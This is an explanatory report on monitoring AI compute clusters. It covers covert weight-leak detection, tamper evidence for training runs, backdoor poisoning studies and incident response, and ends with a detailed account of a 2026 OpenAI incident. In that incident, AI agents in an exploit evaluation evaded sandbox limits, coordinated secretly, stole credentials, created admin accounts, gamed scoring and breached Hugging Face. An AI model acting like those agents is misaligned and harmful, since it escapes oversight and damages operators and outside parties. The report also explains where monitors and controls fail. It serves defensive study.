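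E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the test reacts and depends only on earlier answers.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If one honest answer in ten is suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The chance that honest answers ever push the score to the alarm level of 200 is then at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, as in Kimpson and colleagues' pooled test of power readings. The other 0.5% covers the possibility that q was too low.

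Between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch, so a mismatch alone isn't treated as suspicious. The test also measures how far ahead the expected token was, because rounding often reverses a near-tie but seldom overturns a wide lead. It keeps seven scores, each for a different minimum lead, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this on four models with two simulated attackers, one of which couldn't see the seed. The test detected that attacker in all 1,000 trial sequences for every model, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest answers. For comparison, they treated the 2025 method's most serious flag as an immediate alarm, a use Rinberg and colleagues had never proposed. That rule missed the same attacker every time and raised false alarms in nearly every honest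 sequence.

The other attacker knew the seed, so it could make its changes look more like rounding. The table shows how often the test detected this attacker within 250 answers at three leak rates.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
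| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The two models on which the test failed are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for each token. They produced more mismatches even without an attack, including some where the expected token was well ahead of the alternatives, which made an attacker's mismatches harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design caused the failures.

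The leaks that detection misses are a slow way to steal weights in bulk. At 0.03 bits per token, the example service, which produces a million tokens a second, would take about eight years to leak the full terabyte and 14 months to leak the 144-gigabyte copy. The thief would also have to alter every answer the service gives and find a way to collect them all.

Running the test for longer would catch some of these leaks, but only those that produce suspicious answers more often than q. The estimate of q comes from only 125 honest answers per model, so it can't fall below about 5.6% for any of the seven scores, even if none of those answers was suspicious. An operator could easily collect 100 times as many, which would lower the minimum to less than 0.1% and give more weight to rare but telling mismatches. A larger sample wouldn't help where mismatches really are common among honest answers.

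The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the server was uncompromised when the operator estimated q, and only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same. A new software release or a change in what customers ask about could require a new estimate. The experiments also tested a server handling one request at a time, so they didn't include the changing batches that cause most of the numerical noise in a busy service.

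Even a very slow leak is fast enough for a small secret. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 32-byte encryption key takes about 8,400 tokens, or 17 long answers. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only that key. Neither a bandwidth limit nor this test would reliably stop such a leak, so the operator has to keep backup keys away from any server that answers the public.

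## Can monitoring show that a training run has been tampered with?

A saboteur can ruin a model by changing the training code, the data, a checkpoint or the results that the hardware produces. None of this requires sending data out of the cluster, so limits on outgoing traffic don't help. Host sensors may record the change as it happens, but a harmful edit can look like a researcher's ordinary work. The operator also needs a trustworthy record of what the run should contain, to check the actual run against.

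| Target | Example of tampering | Control that leaves evidence | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | A line that skips some weight updates | Signed code and container images | A harmful change that someone approved |
| Data | Altered examples in a stored file | A hash and version number for each file | Examples that were already harmful on arrival |
| Checkpoint | Weights edited between saving and loading | Hashes and write records | Changes by the program that wrote the file |
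| Hardware results | Wrong answers from a faulty or manipulated GPU | Repeating selected steps | Errors as small as ordinary rounding |

### Code and data

To sign training code, a build system packages it into a container image, calculates the image's hash and signs the hash with a private key. Each host checks the signature before it starts the container and refuses an image that doesn't match. If the scheduler records the hash with the job, an investigator can later retrieve the exact code that ran.

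The signature covers only what is inside the image. Researchers often load scripts from a shared folder when a job starts, and they usually supply settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) on the command line. An intruder could change either without touching the image, so the operator needs to hash these too. A signature also shows only that someone approved the code. An insider who can approve their own changes can get sabotaged code signed, which is a good reason to require a second reviewer.

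The equivalent for data is a manifest, which lists every file with its version and hash. The training job hashes each file as it reads it and compares the result with the manifest. The job should also record the order in which it used the examples, because repeating a step later requires the same batch.

### A checkpoint altered between saving and loading

Suppose the trillion-parameter run in the example saves a 12-terabyte checkpoint at midnight, with each of the 1,000 hosts writing a 12-gigabyte piece. At 2 a.m., an intruder with a storage administrator's password edits a few thousand weights in one piece and resets the file's date. The file's size stays the same. At 5 a.m. a host fails, and the run has to restart from the midnight checkpoint. Stored hashes would expose the change like this:

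1. At midnight, each host calculates the hash of its piece as it writes it. It sends the hash to a separate logging service, along with the job, step and file name.
2. The service accepts new records but doesn't let the hosts change or delete old ones.
3. At 5 a.m., each host hashes its piece again while loading it and compares the result with the service's record.
4. One of the 1,000 hashes doesn't match, so the run rejects the checkpoint and goes back to an earlier one.

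At 1 gigabyte a second per host, the hashing takes 12 seconds.

The mismatch proves that the file has changed since the host hashed it. It doesn't show who changed it or why, and a failing disk could have the same effect. The storage system's write record can help distinguish tampering from disk failure. Only the training job should have written to that file, at midnight, so a write at 2 a.m. by an administrator's account is strong evidence of tampering.

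Anyone who can change a checkpoint must be unable to change its hash. If the hash is stored beside the file, an intruder can replace it with a new hash of the altered file. The hashes should therefore go to a logging service that has its own administrators and gives storage administrators no rights. The write records should go there too, since an intruder with full control of the storage system might edit them.

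Now suppose the intruder took over the training process on one host before midnight and altered the weights in memory. The host hashes the altered weights and sends that hash to the service, so every piece matches at 5 a.m. The write record also shows the expected program, account and time. The match proves only that nobody has changed the file since the compromised process wrote it.

### Repeating the arithmetic

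The operator can check the training process itself by repeating part of the run. Trusted hosts start from an earlier checkpoint, run the approved code on the recorded data and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Repeating one in every 100 intervals between checkpoints adds about 1% to the computation. If the operator picks the intervals at random, it has a 1% chance of catching a saboteur who alters one interval and a 63% chance of catching one who alters 100.

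Rerunning training as a check works best when the rerun should match the original exactly. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained small language models on a single GPU with fixed random seeds. Without a fault, two runs ended with identical weights. When they flipped bits during the calculations, the loss often stayed close to normal, but the weights always differed from those of the clean run. Comparing weights exactly can therefore reveal errors that monitoring the loss would miss.

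Large runs seldom repeat exactly, because of the same order-dependent rounding that affects recomputed answers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

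GPUs split long sums among thousands of threads and may add the parts in whatever order the threads finish, which can change the result. The order can also depend on the number of GPUs, so a small group of checking hosts could get a different result from the full cluster. Each difference then affects the next step. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated clean runs of a model with 135 million parameters and found that the loss at the same step differed by up to 0.0093. By the end of training, the largest difference was 0.0005.

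Developers can force a fixed order, but this can slow training and generally requires repeating the run on the same hardware. Otherwise they have to accept small differences between runs, and a saboteur's changes could go unnoticed among them. Both studies tested accidental faults, so it is unclear how much damage a saboteur could do within that tolerance.

Xia and colleagues avoid much of the rounding problem by immediately repeating a small calculation with the same inputs and weights and comparing 128-bit fingerprints of the two results. They repeat the calculation of queries and keys, the numbers that determine which other tokens the model takes into account. In their tests, errors in this calculation barely disturbed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass, when a batch runs through the model, caused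 larger disturbances that faded. To catch those errors, the system compares the size of each worker's intermediate results with the median for the other workers. The whole system increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

Repeating a computation right away catches accidental errors because a temporary fault is unlikely to cause the same error twice. Malicious code would give the same wrong answer both times, so checking for sabotage requires repeating the computation with separately approved code, preferably on a different host.

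Comparing copies of the model has a similar weakness. Large runs often keep several copies, each of which processes different examples. The copies average their gradients, the proposed corrections to the weights, before they all make the same update. Their weights should therefore match, and confirming this by comparing checksums takes little computation. But as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, a corrupted gradient can enter the average. Every copy then makes the same wrong update, and the checksums still match.

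One method looks for sudden changes in the size of weight updates and repeats the latest step when it finds one. Its developers tested it by injecting faults about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The detector added about 1% to the time per step and raised no false alarms in the clean runs. But the test favoured the detector, because the developers chose the operations where faults had the largest effect and switched the faults off during each repeat. A saboteur who made many small changes could avoid the sudden jump that triggers the detector.

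### Sabotage and ordinary failure

A crashed training job is weak evidence of sabotage. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) cites studies in which about 40% of jobs on large clusters failed before completion. At Meta, jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before their first failure. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, the example's 8,000-GPU run would fail about once an hour. A saboteur who stopped it once a day would add one crash to the roughly 24 that would happen anyway.

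GPUAlert reads a job's output after it ends and sorts any failure into one of 15 types by looking for phrases such as "CUDA out of memory". Agarwal and Ekbal reproduced 12 of the types on a real GPU, and the tool classified those logs almost perfectly. For the other three, which include communication failures between GPUs, they used synthetic logs. The tool also correctly classified 23 of 24 logs from public bug reports.

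The tool helps rule out ordinary faults, but none of its 15 error types is sabotage. A missing-file error looks the same whether a researcher mistyped the path or an intruder deleted the file. A saboteur who controls the training script could also mislead the tool by printing a phrase that matches the wrong rule, because the tool accepts the first match.

Silent data corruption is harder to distinguish from sabotage. It occurs when a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, for example because of a manufacturing defect or ageing. Altenbernd and colleagues report that it disrupted Google's Gemini training about every one to two weeks and a 54-day Meta training run six times. It can make the loss or the gradients jump, but both can also jump in normal training, so a jump is not enough to identify a fault. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that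 wrong values were rare but some were wrong by large factors. A saboteur who altered a few numbers could produce much the same pattern.

A slow run is equally ambiguous. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2026) cites an Alibaba deployment of 100,000 GPUs that had 80 serious slowdowns in 18 months, about one a week. Diagnosing one can take a team of engineers a month. In the paper's own test, a badly placed process made a training job take 10.5% longer. Xu and colleagues' eACGM detector couldn't distinguish the slow runs from the normal ones, but it was running outside the virtual machine, without most of its usual measurements.

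Several kinds of evidence together can separate a hardware fault from tampering:

| Evidence | Hardware fault | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware error records | Often present, but absent in silent corruption | Usually absent |
| Which jobs fail | Any job that uses a particular machine | Jobs of a particular team or project |
| Hashes and signatures | Match, unless storage is faulty | Differ, unless the change came before the hash or signature |
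| Account records | Nothing unusual | A login, cancellation or write by someone with no role in the run |
| Same step repeated on another host | Error disappears | Error remains if it is in the code, data or checkpoint |

NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel* describes a tool that collects the first kind of evidence, including memory errors, driver crashes and overheating. It takes a host out of service after repeated memory errors that the hardware can't correct. NVIDIA calls the tool experimental and advises against using it in production.

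Repeating the step on another host is probably the most informative test. If the error disappears, the problem was on the first host, where either a bad chip or an intruder in the kernel could have caused it. If the error remains, hashes can help show whether someone has changed the code, data or checkpoint.

Records may show exactly what someone did without showing why. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a criminal case in Beijing against an engineer surnamed Wang. In September 2024, he used an old account to log in to a cluster that his team was no longer supposed to use. He used full administrative privileges to start deleting another team's directory, then left work. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after the company had lost 89 terabytes of training material, models and other files.

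Wang said he thought the data was no longer needed. Investigators found that he had agreed to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines, and prosecutors concluded that he deleted the data to make room for it. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. An alarm for mass deletion could have prevented most of the damage, but the evidence of motive came from his contact with the acquaintance.

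### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotaging AI training involves ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In October 2024, Chinese social media users claimed that an intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance had confirmed firing an intern for allegedly interfering with model training. The company disputed the claimed scale of the damage.

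ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million). According to Chen's South China Morning Post article, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, the company alleged that he had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The headline presents the sabotage as fact, but it was then only ByteDance's allegation, and Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

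ByteDance said that the interference took place in June and July 2024 and affected one research project, not its main language models, according to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese news report. UDN also relays an unconfirmed press report that the code made training results swing up and down and that engineers couldn't find the cause.

The outcome became widely known in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed Tian about his new company. According to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays the interview, a court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away all his wages. Tian admitted shutting down another intern's program to free up computing power for other researchers. ITHome mentions no finding that he had tampered with code.

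Scheduler and process records could easily show the act that Tian admitted. The alleged code tampering would be much harder to detect in those records, because the job would keep running and might look like a research idea that wasn't working.

### Poisoned data in a healthy cluster

An attacker can also tamper with a model before its data reaches the developer, because much of the training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many harmful documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

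Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

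Producing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, but altering fine-tuning data requires much more access than publishing a web page.

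Monitoring in the cluster would probably not reveal the poisoned documents. The code would have a valid signature, and the data would match its hashes because the harmful text was there when the developer first hashed it. The GPUs would do the usual calculations, and repeating a step would give the same result. The loss would hardly change either. In a batch of 2 million tokens, 650 tokens of gibberish might raise the average loss by about 0.003, a third of the largest gap that Xia and colleagues found between clean runs.

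Later training may not remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted during initial training survived later clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. After initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't have exposed them. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share that was enough for Souly and colleagues' largest model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The difference may come from when the backdoor was planted, but the experiments also used different models and behaviours.

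A developer has to inspect the text itself to find poisoned documents before training. If someone identifies the documents later, the developer can use the data's hashes and version records to look up which runs used them and which models may have a backdoor.

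## What should happen after an alarm, and what did the 2026 OpenAI incident show?

After an alarm, a responder must decide how much of the cluster to interrupt, usually before knowing whether the alarm is genuine. The Foundation for American Innovation counts this among the gaps in current standards, because the cost of lost computing time complicates containment and recovery decisions. The table lists the main responses, from mildest to most severe.

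| Response | Price on a synchronised training run | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Save evidence | Little or nothing, unless a host has to pause | Doesn't stop the intruder |
| Revoke credentials | Nothing for one person's account, a crash if the job itself needs them | The intruder may hold others |
| Cut a host's network | The whole run waits for a replacement host | The intruder may be on other hosts too |
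| End a job | All work since the last checkpoint | Programs that the job started may keep running |
| Stop a class of jobs | All work of that kind, such as every cybersecurity test | Depends on accurate labels for every job |
| Shut the cluster | 192,000 GPU-hours a day in the running example | Erases whatever was only in memory |

Saving evidence comes first because the other responses can destroy it. Ending a process erases its memory, and reinstalling a host erases its disk. Records that the sensors have already sent to the central server are safe and take no extra work to keep.

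Copying a host's memory can waste more GPU time. Writing 2 terabytes at 5 gigabytes a second takes nearly 7 minutes. If the host has to pause during the copy, the other 999 hosts wait, which wastes about 900 GPU-hours. A DPU could copy the memory while the host keeps running, but some records would change partway through.

Responders also need a way to analyse what they save. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, SecurityBrief UK reports. According to Elastic, Hugging Face had to use its own models because the safety filters on commercial ones blocked the attack material. A developer should find out before an incident which model will analyse malicious code.

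Revoking a credential disrupts little when each person and job has its own. If many jobs share one, revoking it interrupts all of them, which makes responders reluctant to do it. Revoking credentials may also not be enough, because many services sign temporary credentials with a secret key, and an intruder who has copied that key can make new ones until responders replace it.

### What a stop costs, and what checkpoints save

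If a responder cuts off one host's network access during a 1,000-host training run, the other 999 finish their share of the step and wait. The operator has to bring in a spare host and restart from the last checkpoint. The run loses the work done since that checkpoint, plus the time the restart takes.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work, but writing them takes time away from training. If each host in the example writes its 12-gigabyte piece at 1 gigabyte a second and the run pauses meanwhile, each checkpoint costs C = 12 seconds. With T as the time between checkpoints and M as the average time between interruptions, the share of time lost is roughly

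C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent writing checkpoints. The second is the work the run has to repeat after an interruption, which comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when T = √(2CM). With about one ordinary failure an hour, M is 3,600 seconds and the best interval is about five minutes (294 seconds).

| Time between checkpoints | Time spent writing | Work repeated after failures | Average loss per stop |
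|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 0.8% | 67 GPU-hours |
| 5 minutes | 4% | 4% | 333 GPU-hours |
| 15 minutes | 1.3% | 12.5% | 1,000 GPU-hours |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 25% | 2,000 GPU-hours |

Many developers write checkpoints in the background, which shortens the pause and allows a shorter interval.

With five-minute checkpoints and a five-minute restart, isolating one host loses 7.5 minutes of work on 8,000 GPUs. That is 1,000 GPU-hours, or $3,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Ordinary failures already cause the same loss about 24 times a day, so lost computing time is a poor reason to leave a probable intruder on a host. Isolating hosts automatically on weak alarms is harder to justify, because eight false alarms a day, the number in the earlier example of pooled GPU readings, would waste about 4% of the cluster's output.

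*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a way to recover from a failed host that takes less computation. In "dynamic replay", the surviving hosts recompute only the lost part of the training step, without going back to a checkpoint. This should work well after a crash, but it is riskier after a break-in, because the compromised host may already have sent altered results to the others.

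Recovery can cost far more than the stop itself. If an intruder controlled a training process for three days, the operator can't trust any checkpoint from those days and has to go back to an earlier one. Repeating three days of training takes 576,000 GPU-hours, or $1.7 million, and saving checkpoints more often doesn't reduce this loss. To recover, the operator needs old checkpoints and evidence of when the intrusion began.

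Keeping every five-minute checkpoint would take 3.5 petabytes of storage a day. Keeping one per hour for a day and one per day for a month takes about 650 terabytes, which is manageable, although each checkpoint is another copy of the model to protect.

Isolating one of the inference cluster's 100 hosts removes 1% of its capacity. Customers might not notice, so responders can isolate inference hosts on much weaker evidence.

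### Who may stop the work?

A simple rule for deciding when to act is to stop the work if

p > C/L

where p is the chance that the alarm is genuine, C is now the cost of stopping, and L is the loss that stopping would prevent. Suppose L is $30 million. Isolating a host for $3,000 is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is more than 1 in 10,000. Shutting the whole cluster for a day costs $576,000, so the chance would have to be at least 2%. Nobody knows p or L precisely during an incident, but the rule shows why the cheap responses shouldn't wait for proof.

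The on-call responder should therefore be able to save evidence, revoke an account, isolate a host or end a job without asking anyone. They should also be able to stop a class of tests, since that doesn't interrupt the main training run. Shutting down the cluster justifies waking a senior manager, but someone has to decide in advance who that is, who takes over if they don't answer, and what happens if nobody answers.

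The team that owns a job shouldn't have a veto over stopping it. Its members know the job best and can often explain an alarm in minutes, but they also lose the most from an interruption and may be too ready to accept an innocent explanation. There is usually time to decide carefully about restarting, so a second person who wasn't involved in the job should first confirm that the cause is gone.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

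The best public test of these arrangements comes from OpenAI, which in the summer of 2026 was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The AI agents ran in sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Its technical report, published in August, describes three alerts from its monitoring.

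| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What happened to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports in turn | Agents in an ExploitGym run were leaving each other messages on an internal service | They continued |
| 5 July | An outage of the same service | Someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They resumed on 7 July |
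| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | Agents were compromising OpenAI's internal infrastructure | Responders began stopping them the same day |

On 26 June, agents took control of the internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. The first alert came within about a day. Responders investigated and linked the port sweep to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

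Over the next week, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised user and unauthorised storage areas, along with added scripts that could run commands. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version with some new restrictions was running early on 6 July.

AI agents got past the network restrictions and reached the public internet on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. (METR is a non-profit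 that evaluates AI systems.)

OpenAI reports no alert from its own monitoring during the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of its data.

All three of OpenAI's alerts and most of the attack came at a weekend. Neither company has blamed weekend staffing, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among its improvements, paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal, "any day of the week".

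### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The third alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. It went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the damage that OpenAI lists for that day happened in between:

- At 14:43, agents stole credentials from a host and used others to read 956 stored secrets.
- At 15:59, they had full control of a host outside their container.
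- At 16:35, they created a container with extensive privileges on the host beneath it.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account on the package service. Responders deleted it about eight hours later.

Responders didn't initially know which job had caused the alert, and only later connected it to ExploitGym. Until they made that connection, they couldn't have stopped the right runs without also stopping much else. If every identity-related call includes the number of the job that made it, an analyst can look up the job immediately. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research jobs had shared one credential for the package service, which probably made earlier activity harder to trace.

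The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't say that agents used them. An intruder with these credentials might be able to silence a sensor or send false records, so the operator should keep the credentials in a separate store that the monitored hosts can't read.

On 19 July, agents in another run, using a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Clean-up after an incident therefore has to include stored copies and temporary files as well as accounts.

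After the first stops, responders quickly moved to more severe measures. On 20 July, they blocked ExploitGym from starting, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut outgoing network access for research sandboxes. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

OpenAI's responders discovered the link to Hugging Face when they found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had come across the same outside account in its investigation.

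By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job using the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found one more copy still running with little traffic. Stopping a class of jobs requires an accurate inventory, and small jobs are the easiest to miss. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and inference related to the main model and the models derived from it. Ending one test run in June would have been much less disruptive than these shutdowns.

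### Did escalation fail, or did the alerts lack context?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the incident largely as a failure to act, and there is good evidence for this. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a sensor detected a port sweep, a standard sign of intrusion. Responders traced the sweep to the right test and already knew about the agents' messages. A month earlier, another internal team had noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access.

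OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. They allowed the tests to resume with a repaired service but the same kind of agents, which soon found another way out. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The other explanation is that system alerts couldn't show what the agents were trying to do. ExploitGym rewards agents for attacking software, so the on-call staff could easily have taken the port sweep for part of the test, even though it would be alarming on most clusters. Someone reading the agents' reasoning would have had a better chance of noticing that the agents had gone beyond their task. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of some of its agents, but it had concentrated on those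 that write code for its staff and given less attention to research jobs such as these.

Lack of context is a weak explanation for the on-call staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation, so messages between them were a sign that something had gone wrong, whatever the agents' motive. Stopping would also have lost little, because staff could have rerun the test later and no training run depended on it. OpenAI doesn't say why the staff let it continue, so it's unclear whether they lacked authority, instructions or concern.

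The missing context matters more for the days from 8 to 13 July, when agents communicated and reached outside services without setting off any reported alert. But better workload monitoring might have helped then too, since sandboxes need few outside connections. OpenAI has since added more sensors to the hosts and a common standard for monitoring the network and control plane, which suggests the existing sensors didn't cover everything. Even in the first episode, agents had administrator-level control of the package service for more than a week, and the alert that exposed it came after an outage.

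Hugging Face detected the attack from system records, without access to the agents' reasoning. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used a language model to sort its security telemetry and found the compromise by correlating the resulting signals. Its problem was easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because nobody was supposed to be attacking its servers, while OpenAI had to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones on the same hosts.

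Elastic claims that its existing rules cover several stages of the attack on Hugging Face. The rules are meant to detect a data-processing program starting a shell, credentials being collected and later used, and connections to unusual destinations. But Elastic matched the rules to public descriptions of the attack and replayed it with mock data, which doesn't test whether they would have caught the real attack. Elastic also says it isn't claiming complete coverage. It advises keeping the rules on even for approved agents, which seems right.

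The evidence supports both explanations, but for different weeks. In June and early July, OpenAI had enough information to stop the tests, but people didn't escalate it. After 8 July, it seems to have lacked useful alerts of either kind. Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which Axios and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also relied on. METR's review covered the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies.

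### "More than a day" earlier

OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring checks an agent's reasoning and tool calls for signs of cheating, sabotage, data theft or attempts to bypass security controls.

This is plausible, because the models were often explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the test's scoring system. But OpenAI built the current version after the incident, and says that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for ordinary research jobs. A monitor that flagged half of all ExploitGym runs would also have flagged this one, and tired responders might have ignored the alarm. METR, which hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, didn't check the claim.

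Even if the claim is right, a page one day before the attack would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run. OpenAI had already received the port-sweep alert two weeks before the attack, and that hadn't prevented it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced these changes to its monitoring and response, some of which it was still building in August:

- a common minimum of monitoring for identities, networks and the control plane in all research environments;
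- more sensors on hosts, to detect unusual workloads and programs that gain extra privileges;
- decoys that no legitimate job should touch, and automatic tests of whether the security controls work;
- checks on approved network connections for intrusion, data theft and unusual volume;
- chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests for its most capable models, with the aim of covering every job in which a model can use tools;
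- tools that find and stop tests by the type of job, agent or task.

The first four are workload monitoring. Decoys are especially useful in a cluster that runs attack tests, because they don't require anyone to judge an agent's intent. If the operator puts a false credential where no task needs it, any use of it deserves investigation.

The most important change may be setting deadlines for responding to alarms. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitors surface a concern, and to page them at any hour for the most severe ones. Responders may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This pause is an instruction to people, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes it as automatic. OpenAI was still working on software that would end a test if nobody answered.

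The new rule reverses the usual burden of proof. On 27 June, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong. If the rule had also covered the system alert of 19 July, and responders could have identified the right job by 12:33, a pause at that time would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

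The rule is too slow to stop the theft of weights. It allows 30 minutes to notify and 30 to decide, and in that hour a thief with a 1-gigabit connection could send out nearly half of the example's model. The thief could send out the compressed copy in 19 minutes. The network itself has to block large unexpected transfers before people review them.

OpenAI is also writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. Examples of behaviour requiring escalation include attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The messages that responders found in June would have counted as unauthorised coordination, whatever the agents were discussing.

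### Two documents from before the report

Guo and Tomlinson anticipated part of the problem in their draft, SP 800-239, published on 27 July 2026, a month before OpenAI's report. They count AI agents as insiders because agents act autonomously, and they warn that attackers may break out of containers. They recommend monitoring how users reach data and models, and how processes communicate across the cluster. They also recommend "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network. OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential, which was nearly the opposite of zero trust because services couldn't use it to tell the jobs apart.

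The draft has much less guidance on what to do after an alarm. It has no section on incident response, and its recovery advice is about keeping jobs running through hardware faults. OpenAI's on-call staff could not have used it to decide whether to stop a test that had caused a port sweep.

The closest advice is that a person should give final approval for critical actions. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein, says this helps with the response to security events, but Guo and Tomlinson's example is about preventing the release of the wrong model. Requiring approval makes sense before a release or a restart, but operators should be careful about extending it to emergency stops, because the delay could give an intruder more time.

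These omissions could matter even though the draft is voluntary for private companies, because the law firm notes that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in government contracts. The public could comment until 25 September, so a later version may take OpenAI's report into account.

The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis, published in February 2026, came closer to what went wrong. It called for a shared list of types of AI incident, with a playbook (a prepared set of instructions) for each. OpenAI similarly wrote in August that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A port sweep by an approved test could fail to fit clearly into either category, and the safety and security teams might each reasonably leave it to the other.

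The Foundation's proposed playbooks cover theft of weights, poisoned checkpoints, and tampering with training data. None of them fits an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company. A test like ExploitGym also fell outside the Foundation's main case, a training cluster with a single owner.

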